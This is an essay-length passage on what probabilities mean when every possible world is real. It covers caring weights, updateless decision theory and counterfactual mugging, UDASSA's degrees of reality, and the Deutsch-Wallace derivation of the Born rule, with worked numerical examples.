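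as large as possible. A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation one might find oneself in. The number c(w) is the caring weight of world w, and V(w, π) is how good w is if the agent follows π. Garrabrant suggested that one could also think of each world as having its own scale of value, with rates of exchange between the scales.

Most worlds don't affect the agent's choice. The Game of Life world contains no copy of the agent, so it adds the same amount to the total for every policy. Garrabrant concluded that his decisions would be the same whether he cared about all worlds or only those that contain him. B's hope for the creatures is a genuine preference, but B never has occasion to act on it.

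The total also has to be finite. If the weights add up to 1 and every world's value is between −100 and 100, the total is also between −100 and 100, and the order in which the worlds are added doesn't matter. This removes the problem that the coin bet caused under equal weights. Garrabrant thinks values are bounded in this way. When a commenter pointed out that the weights also need a finite sum, he answered that he has a finite mind and can look at only a small piece of the multiverse, so the limit comes from his caring and not from reality. On this view, a world may count for nothing merely because he has never thought of it.

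David Matolcsi also uses caring weights but doubts that simplicity should fix them all. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he sets the limit more deliberately. He divides his caring among several ways of spreading weight over worlds and moments, and none can contribute more than its share. If one has 2 per cent of his caring, filling the whole universe with joy would achieve 2 per cent of what he wants. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought would not raise this to 200 per cent.

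The 2026 forum post *PSA* calls caring weights "a bit unmotivated" because our probabilities should not depend entirely on our preferences. It proposes adding up what happens in all the worlds directly, without weights, using a kind of number for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But it acknowledges that such sums seem to depend on the order of addition. We would still have to choose an order, and that choice could be as arbitrary as a choice of weights.

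Garrabrant's rule also assumes that what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, an assumption Dai had identified five years earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Without it, a set of weights and values is not enough. Suppose someone wants a certain poem to survive in at least one world and doesn't mind how many. Its survival in world 1 is very valuable if it perishes everywhere else, but worth nothing if it also survives in world 2, so its survival in world 1 has no fixed value. Dai's general version therefore assigns values to whole lists of what happens in every world. Garrabrant's sum is the special case in which each world contributes separately.

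### A lottery ticket

Suppose that a ticket costs $2, and that one of ten million tickets wins $1,000,000. If every possible world is real, a buyer can be certain that in some world a person exactly like her up to the draw becomes a millionaire. This is not yet a reason to buy. If she cares no more about the worlds in which one number comes up than about those in which another does, the worlds in which her own number wins get one ten-millionth of the weight. Assuming again that every dollar is worth the same to her, buying is worth

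0.0000001 × 999,998 + 0.9999999 × (−2) = −1.90,

while not buying is worth 0. She should keep her $2. Someone who believes in only one real world would do exactly the same sum. For that person, 0.0000001 is how confident she is of winning, and on Garrabrant's view it is how much the winning worlds matter to her.

A suspects that this leaves something out, because B prepares for some observations more than others without anticipating them. B asks how anticipating differs from preparing. Matolcsi defends a similar idea in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). He takes anticipating an event to mean spending time thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't. Being surprised means ending up in a situation one hadn't planned for. In this sense, the ticket holder expects to lose if she spends the evening on next month's bills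 rather than on choosing a yacht. This accounts for much of what people mean by expecting something, but probably not all of it, since a patient in a dentist's chair may have nothing left to plan and still expect the drill to hurt.

### Why not care very hard about winning?

One commenter asked Garrabrant why, if the weights are a matter of caring, he hadn't tried walking into a casino and caring really hard about winning. Another commenter, Squark, replied that caring hard about winning normally means strongly preferring it to losing, which is a matter of value and leaves the weights unchanged. To change the weights, the gambler would have to care about everything else only in the worlds where he wins. He wouldn't need to think losing especially bad, but he would ignore what happens to him if he loses and make all his plans for the worlds where he wins.

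Two people might buy the lottery ticket for different reasons. Maria wants to win so much that a win would be worth 100 million dollars to her, but she gives the possible worlds their usual weights. Buying is worth about 10 − 2 = 8 dollars to her, so she buys. Tom values a win only at what it pays, but he gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to worlds in which his number wins, so he buys too.

Now suppose that each of them could resign from work before the draw. This would save a winner a tedious month, worth $1,000, and would cost a loser $50,000. For Maria, resigning is worth

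0.0000001 × 1,000 + 0.9999999 × (−50,000) ≈ −50,000,

so she stays in her job, however much she longs to win. For Tom, it is worth

0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × (−50,000) = 949,

so he resigns. In every world where his number does not come up he is out of work, and he accepted this in advance because he hardly cares about those worlds. His weights have no effect on which number comes up.

When the commenter asked whether an ordinary person could choose to become like Tom, Garrabrant answered that he would have to judge such a change by the weights he has now. By the usual weights, becoming like Tom means losing $50,000 in worlds that matter a great deal to gain $1,000 in worlds that matter very little. He thought the question was like asking why he doesn't change his values so that he is satisfied with whatever is true. Most people would not want to do that either, whatever they think about other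 worlds.

Dai had faced the same challenge in the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, where a reader asked why anyone shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds in which everything works out. Dai asked what the reader would do on hearing a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the reader would not put all their money into lottery tickets, they already care about the worlds in which the tickets lose. The reader called this a good point but thought a question would remain about what they would actually experience.

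The reader had also complained that, on this view, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. Dai replied that the right beliefs and decisions still depend in a lawful way on a person's preferences, so thinking something doesn't make it so. Dai's reply explains why people cannot talk themselves into weights they don't have, but it doesn't show that Tom is making a mistake if his weights really are as described. Garrabrant accepts that probabilities are "completely subjective" on his view.

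### How a choice can matter if mathematics is fixed

If worlds are mathematical structures, everything in them is as fixed as the product of 7 and 8, including what the lottery player will do. One commenter told Garrabrant that he should therefore care about almost nothing, since nothing he does will change which structures exist. Heller made a similar complaint on Roz's behalf.

B answers this at the end of the dialogue, when A finds the thought that we do not exist depressing. B still has the power to change "my own little piece of mathematics", namely the output of B's decision procedure. "Change" is used loosely here, because the output never goes from one thing to another. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a fuller account, in which Dai imagines an agent that is a program, S. It receives an input X, made up of all its memories and everything it senses, and returns an output, which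 is its decision. Any larger program that runs S on X will continue one way if S returns Y and another way if S returns Z. The choice also has consequences in programs that contain a different part, S′, in place of S, if S′ always gives the same output as S for logical reasons, as two different methods of multiplication do. A physical universe with the agent in it counts as one more program that uses S. The agent works out how all these programs would run for each possible output, and returns the output whose results it likes best.

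The agent's deliberation determines its output, even though that output is fixed. A calculator shows 56 because it multiplies 7 by 8, although the product could not have been anything else. If a machine opens a door whenever the display reads 56, the door opens because of that multiplication too.

The remaining case is a being in another world who is exactly like Roz up to the moment of decision and then lets the child drown. Two beings who run the same procedure on the same input get the same output, so if Roz's procedure returns "save the child", the other being must be running a different procedure, perhaps one that differs in a detail that had never mattered before. In Heller's story, the first sign of the difference is the spin of an electron. If the spin merely reflects a difference between the two procedures, the same answer applies. If the spin is random and determines what each woman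 does, then neither woman's deliberation settles her action, and it is hard to see why anyone should praise or blame her.

Roz's decision doesn't affect what beings who run other procedures do. Let k be the number of children they save, counting each child by the caring weight of its world, and let m be the total caring weight of the worlds in which Roz's procedure faces a drowning child. If the procedure returns "save", the total is k + m, and if it returns "walk on", the total is k. Roz therefore has a reason to save the child whenever m is greater than zero.

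But only one of these outputs is mathematically possible, so to compare them Roz has to consider what would follow from something impossible. Hill needed impossible worlds for a similar reason. It helps that Roz does not know which output is impossible until she finishes deliberating. She can compare the two in the way that mathematicians ask what would follow if a conjecture were true and if it were false. Neither Dai nor Garrabrant has a full theory of such reasoning.

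Dai proposed the mathematical multiverse as the default setting for a theory of decision, for two reasons. We cannot rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and we may care directly about some of them whether or not they exist physically. An agent with such preferences would try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that it can reason about and that depend logically on its decisions. So Dai had already suggested in 2009 that someone could care about a structure without asking whether it exists. Garrabrant added the stronger claim that whether it exists is not a meaningful question.

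### Paying for a prize in another world

Dai's 2009 post was the first description of updateless decision theory, though the name came later. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to August of that year, about five months after Vladimir Nesov introduced a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version of the puzzle, an agent has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the money.

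An agent that updates on what it sees will now give all the weight to heads. It will have $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses, so it refuses. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing, yet followers of either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. If the coin then landed heads, they would want to break that agreement.

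An updateless agent keeps the weights it had before the toss and compares policies. The policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (100 − 100) + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000) = 5,050,

and the policy of refusing is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100.

So the agent pays.

Paying $100 after seeing heads can make sense if both worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. When it sees the coin, the agent learns only which world it is in. In the tails world, someone with the same decision procedure really does receive $10,000 because the procedure pays on heads, and the agent may care about that person as much after seeing the coin as before. Paying can look absurd if the weights are instead beliefs about which world is real. The agent then knows that the tails world is not real and that nobody will receive $10,000, so it seems to be giving away $100 for nothing.

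The agent could also care somewhat less about a world after learning that it is in a different one. This would make little difference in the original puzzle, where giving up $100 for $10,000 is worthwhile as long as the tails world has more than a hundredth of the weight of the heads world. But suppose the prize is only $101. With equal weights, paying gains 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 101 = 0.50. If the agent reduces the weight of the tails world by 1 per cent, the result is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.495 × 101 = −0.005, and it should refuse. Caring weights therefore help explain why someone would pay, but they don't require anyone to. A person who believes in only one real world might also pay, because paying is the policy they would have chosen before the toss.

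Observations still affect what an updateless agent does, because they are inputs to its procedure. On seeing heads, Dai's agent looks for the programs that use S with the input "heads". It can ignore programs that never do this and aren't affected by its answer, but it doesn't have to set their weights to zero. Matolcsi describes evidence similarly. If he learns that he can't influence some part of what he cares about, he turns his efforts to the rest.

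*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule matching outputs to inputs, before it receives any input. It considers every possible policy, picks the one with the highest expected utility, and then returns the output that policy assigns to the input it receives. Choosing a whole policy helps when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose two copies wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one says "left" and the other says "right". A copy that considers only its own answer has no reason to prefer either word, but the policy "left in room 1, right in room 2" always wins.

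### Uncertainty about logic

The calculation for counterfactual mugging assumed that the predictor is always right. A real agent would have to judge whether this is true, and caring weights can't help with that. The predictor's forecast is the result of a computation. Given the agent's procedure, that computation gives the same result in every world where it runs correctly, so there are no worlds with the other result for the agent to care about.

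Let q be the agent's probability that the predictor forecasts payment, supposing that the agent's procedure pays, and let s be the same probability supposing that it refuses. Paying is then worth

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q,

and refusing is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000s) = 100 + 5,000s.

The agent should pay if q exceeds s by more than 0.01. Each 0.5 in these sums can be a caring weight, but q and s must be degrees of belief. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves open where they come from. Dai assumes that the agent has some "mathematical intuition" that supplies them, and regards even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty as a placeholder.

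Garrabrant agrees that any probabilities left in his account must come from uncertainty about logic, which he treats as a separate issue. This separation becomes awkward if someone offers the coin bet's payoffs, a gain of $6 or a loss of $4, on whether some very remote digit of pi is even. The digit is the same in every possible world, so if it is odd, everyone who takes the bet loses. A person who cannot compute the digit would still sensibly give each result a probability of one half and accept. She does the same sum as for the coin and may feel just as unsure, yet on Garrabrant's view the one half is a belief when she bets on the digit and a preference when she bets on the coin.

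Beliefs of this kind also affect the weights. When A asks whether B cares more about our world or the Game of Life world, B cannot say, because B is not sure which is simpler. The length of the shortest program for a world is a mathematical fact, and B can only estimate it. B does not think this matters much in practice, since our world is far easier to change.

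## The view that existence matters: one real world, or degrees of reality

Speaker A in Garrabrant's dialogue never gives up the view that wishes about things that really exist count for far more than wishes about mathematical patterns. The ordinary view of probability supports A, because it holds that only one possible world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about that world.

### One real world

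One attraction of this view is that it allows people's probabilities to be wrong. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi would not treat this as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream. If only one world is real, the mistake is easy to explain. Bigfoot either is or isn't next door, and a lifetime of rooms without Bigfoot is evidence that he isn't. But if probabilities measure how much someone cares about different worlds, this person may simply care a great deal about worlds with Bigfoot next door, and Garrabrant can object only on the basis of his own preferences.

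Whether a world exists also seems to settle whether it contains anybody to care about. Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, describes an "l-zombie" (logical zombie), a program that would simulate a conscious person if it were run. Nothing in the physical world ever runs it, so nobody has the experiences. If l-zombies are possible, the creatures in Garrabrant's Game of Life story could be examples. Their history would still be a mathematical fact, but it would contain no happiness, and B's hope for their welfare would be misplaced. The child who drowns in another world when Roz saves Righty could also be an l-zombie. Roz would then have the usual reason to row out, which is that a real child will live and no other real child will die.

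In a comment on Garrabrant's dialogue, Abram Demski asked what follows if some things do exist and existence is in limited supply. Garrabrant had claimed that his view leaves ordinary decisions unchanged. Demski replied that this was not true for him, because he would start to care about things differently if he discovered that existence means nothing and that all possibilities are on a par.

Demski therefore treats the idea as a hypothesis that evidence could support. Russell Standish's book *Theory of Nothing* derives the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, from assumptions that are supposed to concern only an ideal observer. If the derivation worked, Demski would take it as strong evidence for Garrabrant's side, because some very odd physics would follow from just the idea of an observer somewhere in mathematics. But Demski is not convinced, because Standish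 assumes complex numbers, and their role in quantum mechanics is one of the things that needs explaining.

This shows that Garrabrant can't promise everyone that they could keep their preferences without A's meaning of "exists", though it doesn't show that the word has that meaning. Even his own preferences may depend on it. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, a reader called kokotajlod asked Garrabrant to suppose that someone proved that there is an objective measure and that it favours simple worlds. The reader bet that Garrabrant would be delighted and go back to valuing all worlds equally. If so, Garrabrant had never really valued simplicity and had only needed a substitute for an objective measure.

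Garrabrant agreed that he would not count simplicity twice. If one world mattered a thousand times as much to him as another, and was also a thousand times as real, he would still weigh it a thousand times as much, not a million. He thinks that each world has a single weight, and that an objective weight would "trump" his own. He therefore concedes to A that existence would matter if there were such a thing, and the two disagree only about whether there is.

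Dai's difficulties with the one-world view remain, but some are less serious than others. Saying that this world is real for no reason is not a serious problem, since explanations have to stop somewhere. Dai's objection that it would take great luck for the real world to contain anybody assumes that something picked the real world at random. But Dai also objects that nobody knows anything about such a process, and if so, nobody can say that a lifeless world was more likely.

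That leaves the question of how confident to be in each world before there is any evidence. The universal prior is a popular answer, but Matolcsi repeats a problem that Dai raised for it. Suppose trustworthy aliens arrive and say they own a device that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. The universal prior covers only worlds that programs can generate, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, and no demonstration could raise it.

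### Degrees of reality

Someone who believes in many worlds can still hold that existence matters, by supposing that worlds exist to different degrees. The one-world view is then the extreme case, in which a single world has all the existence. The most detailed proposal of this kind is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and later abandoned it. In *UD + ASSA*, Hal Finney (2005) used the universal distribution to describe what exists and the self-selection assumption to describe, roughly, what we can know, and admitted that the first was stronger than the second. LessWrong's *UDASSA* lists later posts on it by Paul Christiano (2011) and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021).

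Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) to conscious experiences as well as to universes, since he regarded both as patterns of information. Under the self-selection assumption, people should reason as if their present experience were drawn at random from all experiences, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, similarly starts with the states of observers and assumes neither a world nor any physical laws. Its one postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what an observer will see next.

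Matolcsi explains why we can't just weight whole universes by simplicity and count everyone inside them equally. Suppose that for every number n there is a universe whose laws take n bits to write down and which contains 4ⁿ inhabited planets. Its weight is 1/2ⁿ, so it adds 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ planets to the weighted count, and the total grows without limit as n rises. The weight must therefore also decrease within each universe.

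UDASSA does this with a pointer, a set of instructions for finding one observer at one moment. An observer's weight depends on the combined length of the program for the universe and the pointer. Matolcsi suggests a pointer to himself that would define temperature, distance and time, find the coldest spot in the history of the universe (which he believes humans created), and then give his distance from it in years and kilometres.

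For example, imagine a universe whose laws take 200 bits and which contains an endless row of numbered rooms, each with one person in it, all having the same experiences. The instruction "find the person in the room with this number" takes another 50 bits, and the room number follows in binary. The number is written with one extra zero in front for every digit after the first, so that the computer can detect where it ends. Room 1 is written as 1, which takes one bit. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, so it is written as 0001010, which takes seven.

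| Person | Laws | Instruction | Room number | Total bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 200 | 50 | 1 | 251 | 1/2²⁵¹ |
| Room 10 | 200 | 50 | 7 | 257 | 1/2²⁵⁷ |
| Room 1,000,000 | 200 | 50 | 39 | 289 | 1/2²⁸⁹ |

The person in room 1 is 64 times as real as the person in room 10, and about 275 billion times as real as the person in room 1,000,000. There are infinitely many rooms, but the people in them have a finite total weight. Leaving out the 250 bits they have in common, the person in room 1 has weight 1/2, those in rooms 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, those in the next four rooms have 1/32 each, and so on. The total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

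Suppose there is also a second universe, whose laws take 210 bits to specify. Its only inhabitant, whom a 38-bit pointer can locate, has the same experiences as everyone in the rooms. Specifying this person takes 248 bits in total, which gives a weight of 1/2²⁴⁸. The people in the rooms have a combined weight of 1/2²⁵⁰, a quarter as much. If no other programs matter, anyone with these experiences should be 80 per cent confident of being the lone inhabitant of the second universe, even though its laws are more complicated and the first universe contains infinitely many such people.

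### What the weights are good for

A rule based only on counting people would work badly here. It would make everyone certain that they are in the infinite universe, and then it could not give the rooms equal probabilities, because there are infinitely many of them.

UDASSA also helps with a puzzle about the far future. Scientists expect the universe to end as a thin gas of drifting atoms. If the gas lasts forever, atoms will occasionally come together by chance to form a Boltzmann brain, a working brain with somebody's present thoughts and memories. If there are infinitely many Boltzmann brains and only finitely many ordinary ones, each of us seems almost certain to be a Boltzmann brain. But specifying where in the gas such a brain appears would take an enormous number of bits, so UDASSA gives it hardly any weight.

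Matolcsi at first thought that this solved the problem entirely, but a reader pointed out that a copy can be located with a shorter description, by adding "now find the first copy of this in the soup" to the pointer to the ordinary person. If the addition takes 20 bits, the copy gets about a millionth of the original's weight, which is small but no longer astronomically small. Matolcsi accepted the correction and added that nobody can do much for a Boltzmann brain anyway.

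A limited total also gives some protection against extravagant promises. Suppose a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic to give happy lives to more people than anyone could count. If the total weight is 1, and spending the money on an ice cream would improve one part in 10²⁰ of it, then nothing the stranger offers can matter more than about 10²⁰ times as much as the ice cream. It is then reasonable to refuse if the chance that he can deliver is below one in 10²⁰.

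Christiano saw another advantage in the case of a simulated person on a computer with wires two atoms thick. If engineers gradually split it into two computers with wires one atom thick, it is hard to say when one person becomes two. According to Christiano, the total weight never changes, because there were already two pointers to the person on the thick computer, one for each layer. This also means that simulated people should pay for thicker wires, although they would never notice the difference.

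### Problems with pointers

Carlsmith objects that nothing about the person in room 1 explains why they should be more real than their neighbours. He tests the idea with a bet. Somebody wakes in room 1 and later in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, they can take a bet that pays $30 if they are in room 1 and costs $70 if they are in room 2. With the room numbers used above, room 1 has four times the weight of room 2, so the bet is worth

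0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−70) = 10,

and it looks good. But the person takes it in both rooms and ends up $40 poorer every time.

No one knows which pointers are the shortest, either. In another of Carlsmith's examples, ten people are in a row of rooms numbered with the first ten primes from left to right. Each room also has a hat, and the hats get bigger from right to left. The shortest pointer might be to the person with the lowest number, at the left end, or to the person with the smallest hat, at the right end, and the answer could depend on the programming language. Even the division into a universe and a pointer is a guess, since the shortest program that produces someone's experiences might not have separate parts for the two. Christiano told Carlsmith that he did not straightforwardly endorse this division.

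Matolcsi found and fixed a further problem that arises in quantum physics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch, and the results people have recorded look random. A pointer to a random branch has to list its results one by one, so it is extremely long. The version of the prior that Matolcsi started from gives all descriptions of exactly n bits a combined share of roughly 1/n², so descriptions of a million bits or more get only about a millionth in total. Nearly all the weight would then go to observers whose results look random but come from a short program. No observation rules this out, but it is a suspicious implication for a theory of probability.

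He fixes this by letting a short program describe a probability distribution instead of a single result. "Toss a fair coin a million times" is a short instruction, and its weight is spread over every sequence the coin could produce. Each irregular sequence still gets very little, but together they get most of the weight, so being in a random-looking branch is not surprising. This appears to be close to the version academics use.

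The repair makes some Boltzmann brains count again, because "pick a random moment in the first trillion trillion trillion years" is a short instruction too. But Matolcsi thinks nearly all Boltzmann brains experience chaotic noise, so seeing an orderly world is very strong evidence that you aren't one.

### Golden obelisks

The repaired view still has other problems. Suppose that a universe contains 2⁶⁰ civilisations, so that it takes about 60 bits to pick one out. If one of them builds a golden obelisk larger than any other, the description "the civilisation with the largest golden obelisk" might take only 20 bits. Its people would then have made themselves 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as real. All the others have the same reason to build, so civilisations that believed in UDASSA would put their resources into ever larger obelisks. Matolcsi, who adapted the case from a comment by two other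 writers, means the obelisks as a joke but expects that a race about as silly would happen. He also finds it very strange that anyone could change how real things are by piling up gold.

In another case he describes, people live in a universe that will eventually run out of usable energy. They design a better one, where time and resources never run out, and write a program for it that includes uploaded copies of their own brains. The program is so long that the better universe has almost no reality, and they can't run it themselves because it never finishes. So they print copies of it throughout their galaxies. "Run the most common text in this universe" is now a fairly short description of the better world, so under UDASSA the printing has made that world far more real.

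Simulations make it hard to use such weights as probabilities. People today seem to live in the brief period when their species will either spread to other planets or die out. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi argues that a powerful civilisation might simulate minds who believe they live in such a period. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that it uses a billionth of its resources this way would be enough for simulated minds to vastly outweigh real ones. Simulations of one person making one decision need the least computing power, so there might be more of them than of any other kind. Then the probability that someone will feel rain when they step outside, unlike the ordinary chance of rain, depends mostly on what sort of simulation they might be in.

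Matolcsi's more basic objection is that nobody could detect degrees of reality. If the far side of a room were much less real than the near side, a person who walked across would notice nothing. At most, people might infer that their present moment is probably one of the more real ones. But this inference could lead somebody in a barely real moment to make a bad decision that affects very real moments later. Even if reality did come in degrees, people would still have to choose how much to care about each degree. Matolcsi therefore drops degrees of reality and treats the weights as measures of how much a person cares about each world. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he adds that caring can include judgement calls, which lets him refuse to count obelisks.

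This objection seems stronger against degrees of reality than against a single real world. Someone who believes in l-zombies can at least say that unreal people have no experiences. If one person has a trillionth as much reality as another but exactly the same experiences, it is much harder to say what the less real person lacks.

### Acting as if existence matters

Fallenstein thinks the measureless multiverse is more likely than any theory on which some experiences are more real than others, but recommends acting for now as if existence matters.

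The argument starts with a story. On finishing the post, the reader hears a bell and then a sonorous voice, which announces that we live in a multiverse without a measure and had better deal with it. Everyone on Earth who is awake and can hear hears it too. If all possible worlds are real, this happens to somebody. So a person could adopt the following policy. Until something this disorderly happens, they look for a better theory of existence and avoid anything that would kill them if the measureless hypothesis is false. After one such event, they start acting on the measureless hypothesis. The voice's exact words don't matter. When a reader asked about a voice that denied the multiverse, Fallenstein agreed that it would have the same effect. (The reader's own money was on a hallucination or a prank.)

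An example with invented numbers shows how the policy could be worthwhile. Suppose the measureless multiverse has a probability of 90 per cent and the hypothesis that existence matters has the remaining 10 per cent. If the multiverse is measureless, acting on that from the start is worth 10 units, 6 from orderly worlds and 4 from worlds with one disorderly event. People who wait for a disorderly event before doing so get only the 4, because no such event happens in the orderly worlds. If existence matters, acting accordingly is worth 60 units.

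| | Measureless multiverse (90%) | Existence matters (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act on the measureless hypothesis now** | 10 | 0 |
| **Wait for a disorderly event** | 4 | 60 |

Acting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6. Waiting is slightly better, even though the measureless multiverse has a probability of 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the 4. Describing a world with a mysterious voice takes many extra bits. If it took a hundred, someone who cared strictly by simplicity would give such a world almost no weight, and all 10 units would come from the orderly worlds. Waiting would then be worth only 0.1 × 60 = 6, and acting now would be better. Fallenstein accepts this, but doesn't care about simplicity that much. To Fallenstein, a simple world where one very strange thing happens still seems fairly simple, and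 not much less important than one where nothing strange happens.

The 60 is harder to defend. Fallenstein thinks that if "actually experienced" has an objective meaning, whether one experiences a tomorrow or dies under a car today matters enormously more than the difference one strange event makes to a world. That may be right, but the two hypotheses disagree about what there is to value, and it is unclear how to measure value under both on the same scale. Any number below 54 would reverse the verdict.

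Garrabrant replied that he would care about worlds in much the same way whether the weights were his own or an objective measure of reality, so he would act the same under either hypothesis and have nothing to hedge against. His first reaction had been the same as Fallenstein's, but on reflection he thought he might really care about simplicity that much. He pictured each universe as an endless string of bits that begins with a program. Short programs begin far more of these strings than long ones do, so a person who cares about all strings equally gives simple programs more weight, which makes the weighting seem fair after all. He admitted that many of these strings describe the same universe, because the program never reads the remaining bits, and that a million copies of one good thing can seem worth less than a million different good things. But he suspected that this feeling makes sense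 only within a single universe.

Fallenstein answered that this didn't matter, because a world with one disorderly event still seems pretty simple, whatever its length in bits, and so little is lost by waiting. Fallenstein agreed that the argument has no force if people would act the same way on both hypotheses, but they might not. For example, the idea of "all possible programs" could turn out to be contradictory, so that fewer experiences are mathematically possible than people suppose, and no version of anyone ever sees purple pumpkins fall from the sky. Fallenstein gives this only a small chance but thinks it deserves some research.

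Fallenstein also doubted that an objective measure would match Garrabrant's weights, since no single guess about the true measure deserves even a 50 per cent probability. Reality might consist only of an infinite space and the branches of quantum mechanics, with no other mathematical universes, and then the true measure would look nothing like the universal prior. Garrabrant answered that if there is a true measure, it is reasonably likely to give all its weight to one universe. But he had also said that risk aversion might make him care less about complicated universes if only one universe existed, so by his own account he has a reason to hedge against that possibility.

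## Quantum branches: can rationality dictate how much to care?

Garrabrant conceded that an objective measure, if there were one, would override his own weights. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, assigns each branch a number that could serve as such a measure. The people who work on this interpretation have also made the closest study of how to choose when every outcome happens.

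A particle can be in a combination of two states, such as "spin up" and "spin down". Each part of the combination has an amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is that part's weight. The weights add up to 1. When someone measures the spin, the measuring device and the person become part of the combination. In one part the device shows "up" and the person sees "up", and in the other the device shows "down" and the person sees "down". Contact with the surroundings soon stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other, which physicists call decoherence. Each part is then a branch that behaves much like an ordinary world. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the branch weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Textbooks treat these weights as the probabilities of seeing each result. This is the Born rule, and experiments agree with it. But if both results are certain to occur,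 it is unclear what the 2/3 is a probability of.

### Caring about successors

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003) argues that a branch's weight need not be a probability of anything. Suppose Alice is about to measure a particle's spin. Simon Saunders, another philosopher, argued that she should feel uncertain about which of her two successors she will become, since she cannot expect to see both results at once. Greaves replies that people can be uncertain only about facts they don't know, and Alice knows all the facts. One successor will see "up", the other will see "down", and both will be continuous with her in the way that people normally are with their later selves.

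What Alice still needs to know is how to weigh her successors' interests. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. With the weights above, signing is worth

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3,

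so she should not sign. On Greaves's reading, the 2/3 measures how much a rational Alice cares about the successor with the olives. This is close to the rule that Garrabrant proposed a decade later, except that his weights are a matter of personal preference and hers are a requirement of rationality.

As a small repair, Baker (2006) suggests in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that we describe agents as caring about branches rather than successors, because a person who dies in a branch has no successor there. People who write wills already care about what happens after their deaths.

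### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

Greaves's proposal gives the weights a possible meaning, but no reason why anyone has to care in these proportions. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality requires people to do so, and the philosopher David Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed Deutsch's argument into a mathematical proof.

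In the simplest case, a spin measurement produces two branches of equal weight. Bet A pays a prize in the up branch, and bet B pays the same prize in the down branch. After either bet, the agent's successors in both branches destroy all record of the spin, which they don't mind doing because they care only about the prize. Both bets then lead to exactly the same physical state, with the prize in one branch of weight 1/2 and no prize in the other. Since it makes no sense to prefer a state to itself, the agent must be indifferent between the bets, and so must care equally about the two branches.

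People have long reasoned this way about dice, giving each face equal probability because the cube is symmetric. But a die lands on only one face, so something about the throw has to break the symmetry, and we then need probabilities for the different ways of throwing it. Wallace points out that if every result occurs, nothing has to break the symmetry.

Now let the weights be 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, with the prize in the up branch. The successor there measures a second particle, which splits the branch into two, each with weight 1/3. Both contain the prize, so nobody has gained or lost anything. All three branches now have equal weight, so by the argument from symmetry, the agent gives each a third of her concern. Since the split made no difference to her, the original up branch must have had two thirds of her concern. Weights of 7/10 and 3/10 work the same way, with seven equal branches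 against three, and further steps extend the result to weights that cannot be written as fractions.

The proof assumes that a rational agent's preferences are consistent with one another and depend only on the physical state that an act produces, not on how one describes that state. It also assumes that she does not prefer a plan if her successors would all rather do something else. Wallace calls this diachronic consistency. Finally, it assumes what Wallace calls branching indifference, which means she does not care whether a branch splits if everyone's reward stays the same.

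### Counting branches

The argument fails without branching indifference. Suppose an agent cares equally about every branch because all her successors are equally real. The prize is worth 60 to her. After the first measurement, one branch in two has it, so the bet is worth 30. If her successor in the up branch then measures an irrelevant particle, that branch splits, so two branches in three have the prize and the bet is worth 40. She would therefore give up as much as 10 to have the second measurement made. She accepts the argument for equal weights, but she denies that the up branch mattered as much before the split as its two parts together do afterwards.

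Greaves and Wallace both reply that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Decoherence defines branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing the quantum state can change their number enormously while hardly changing the total weight of the branches with a given result. How finely to divide the state is also arbitrary, and branching is normally continuous. In the unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace, 2005), Wallace adds that nobody could act on a preference about branching, because branching happens everywhere all the time. He compares such a preference to wanting to date someone who has a prime number of atoms in their body.

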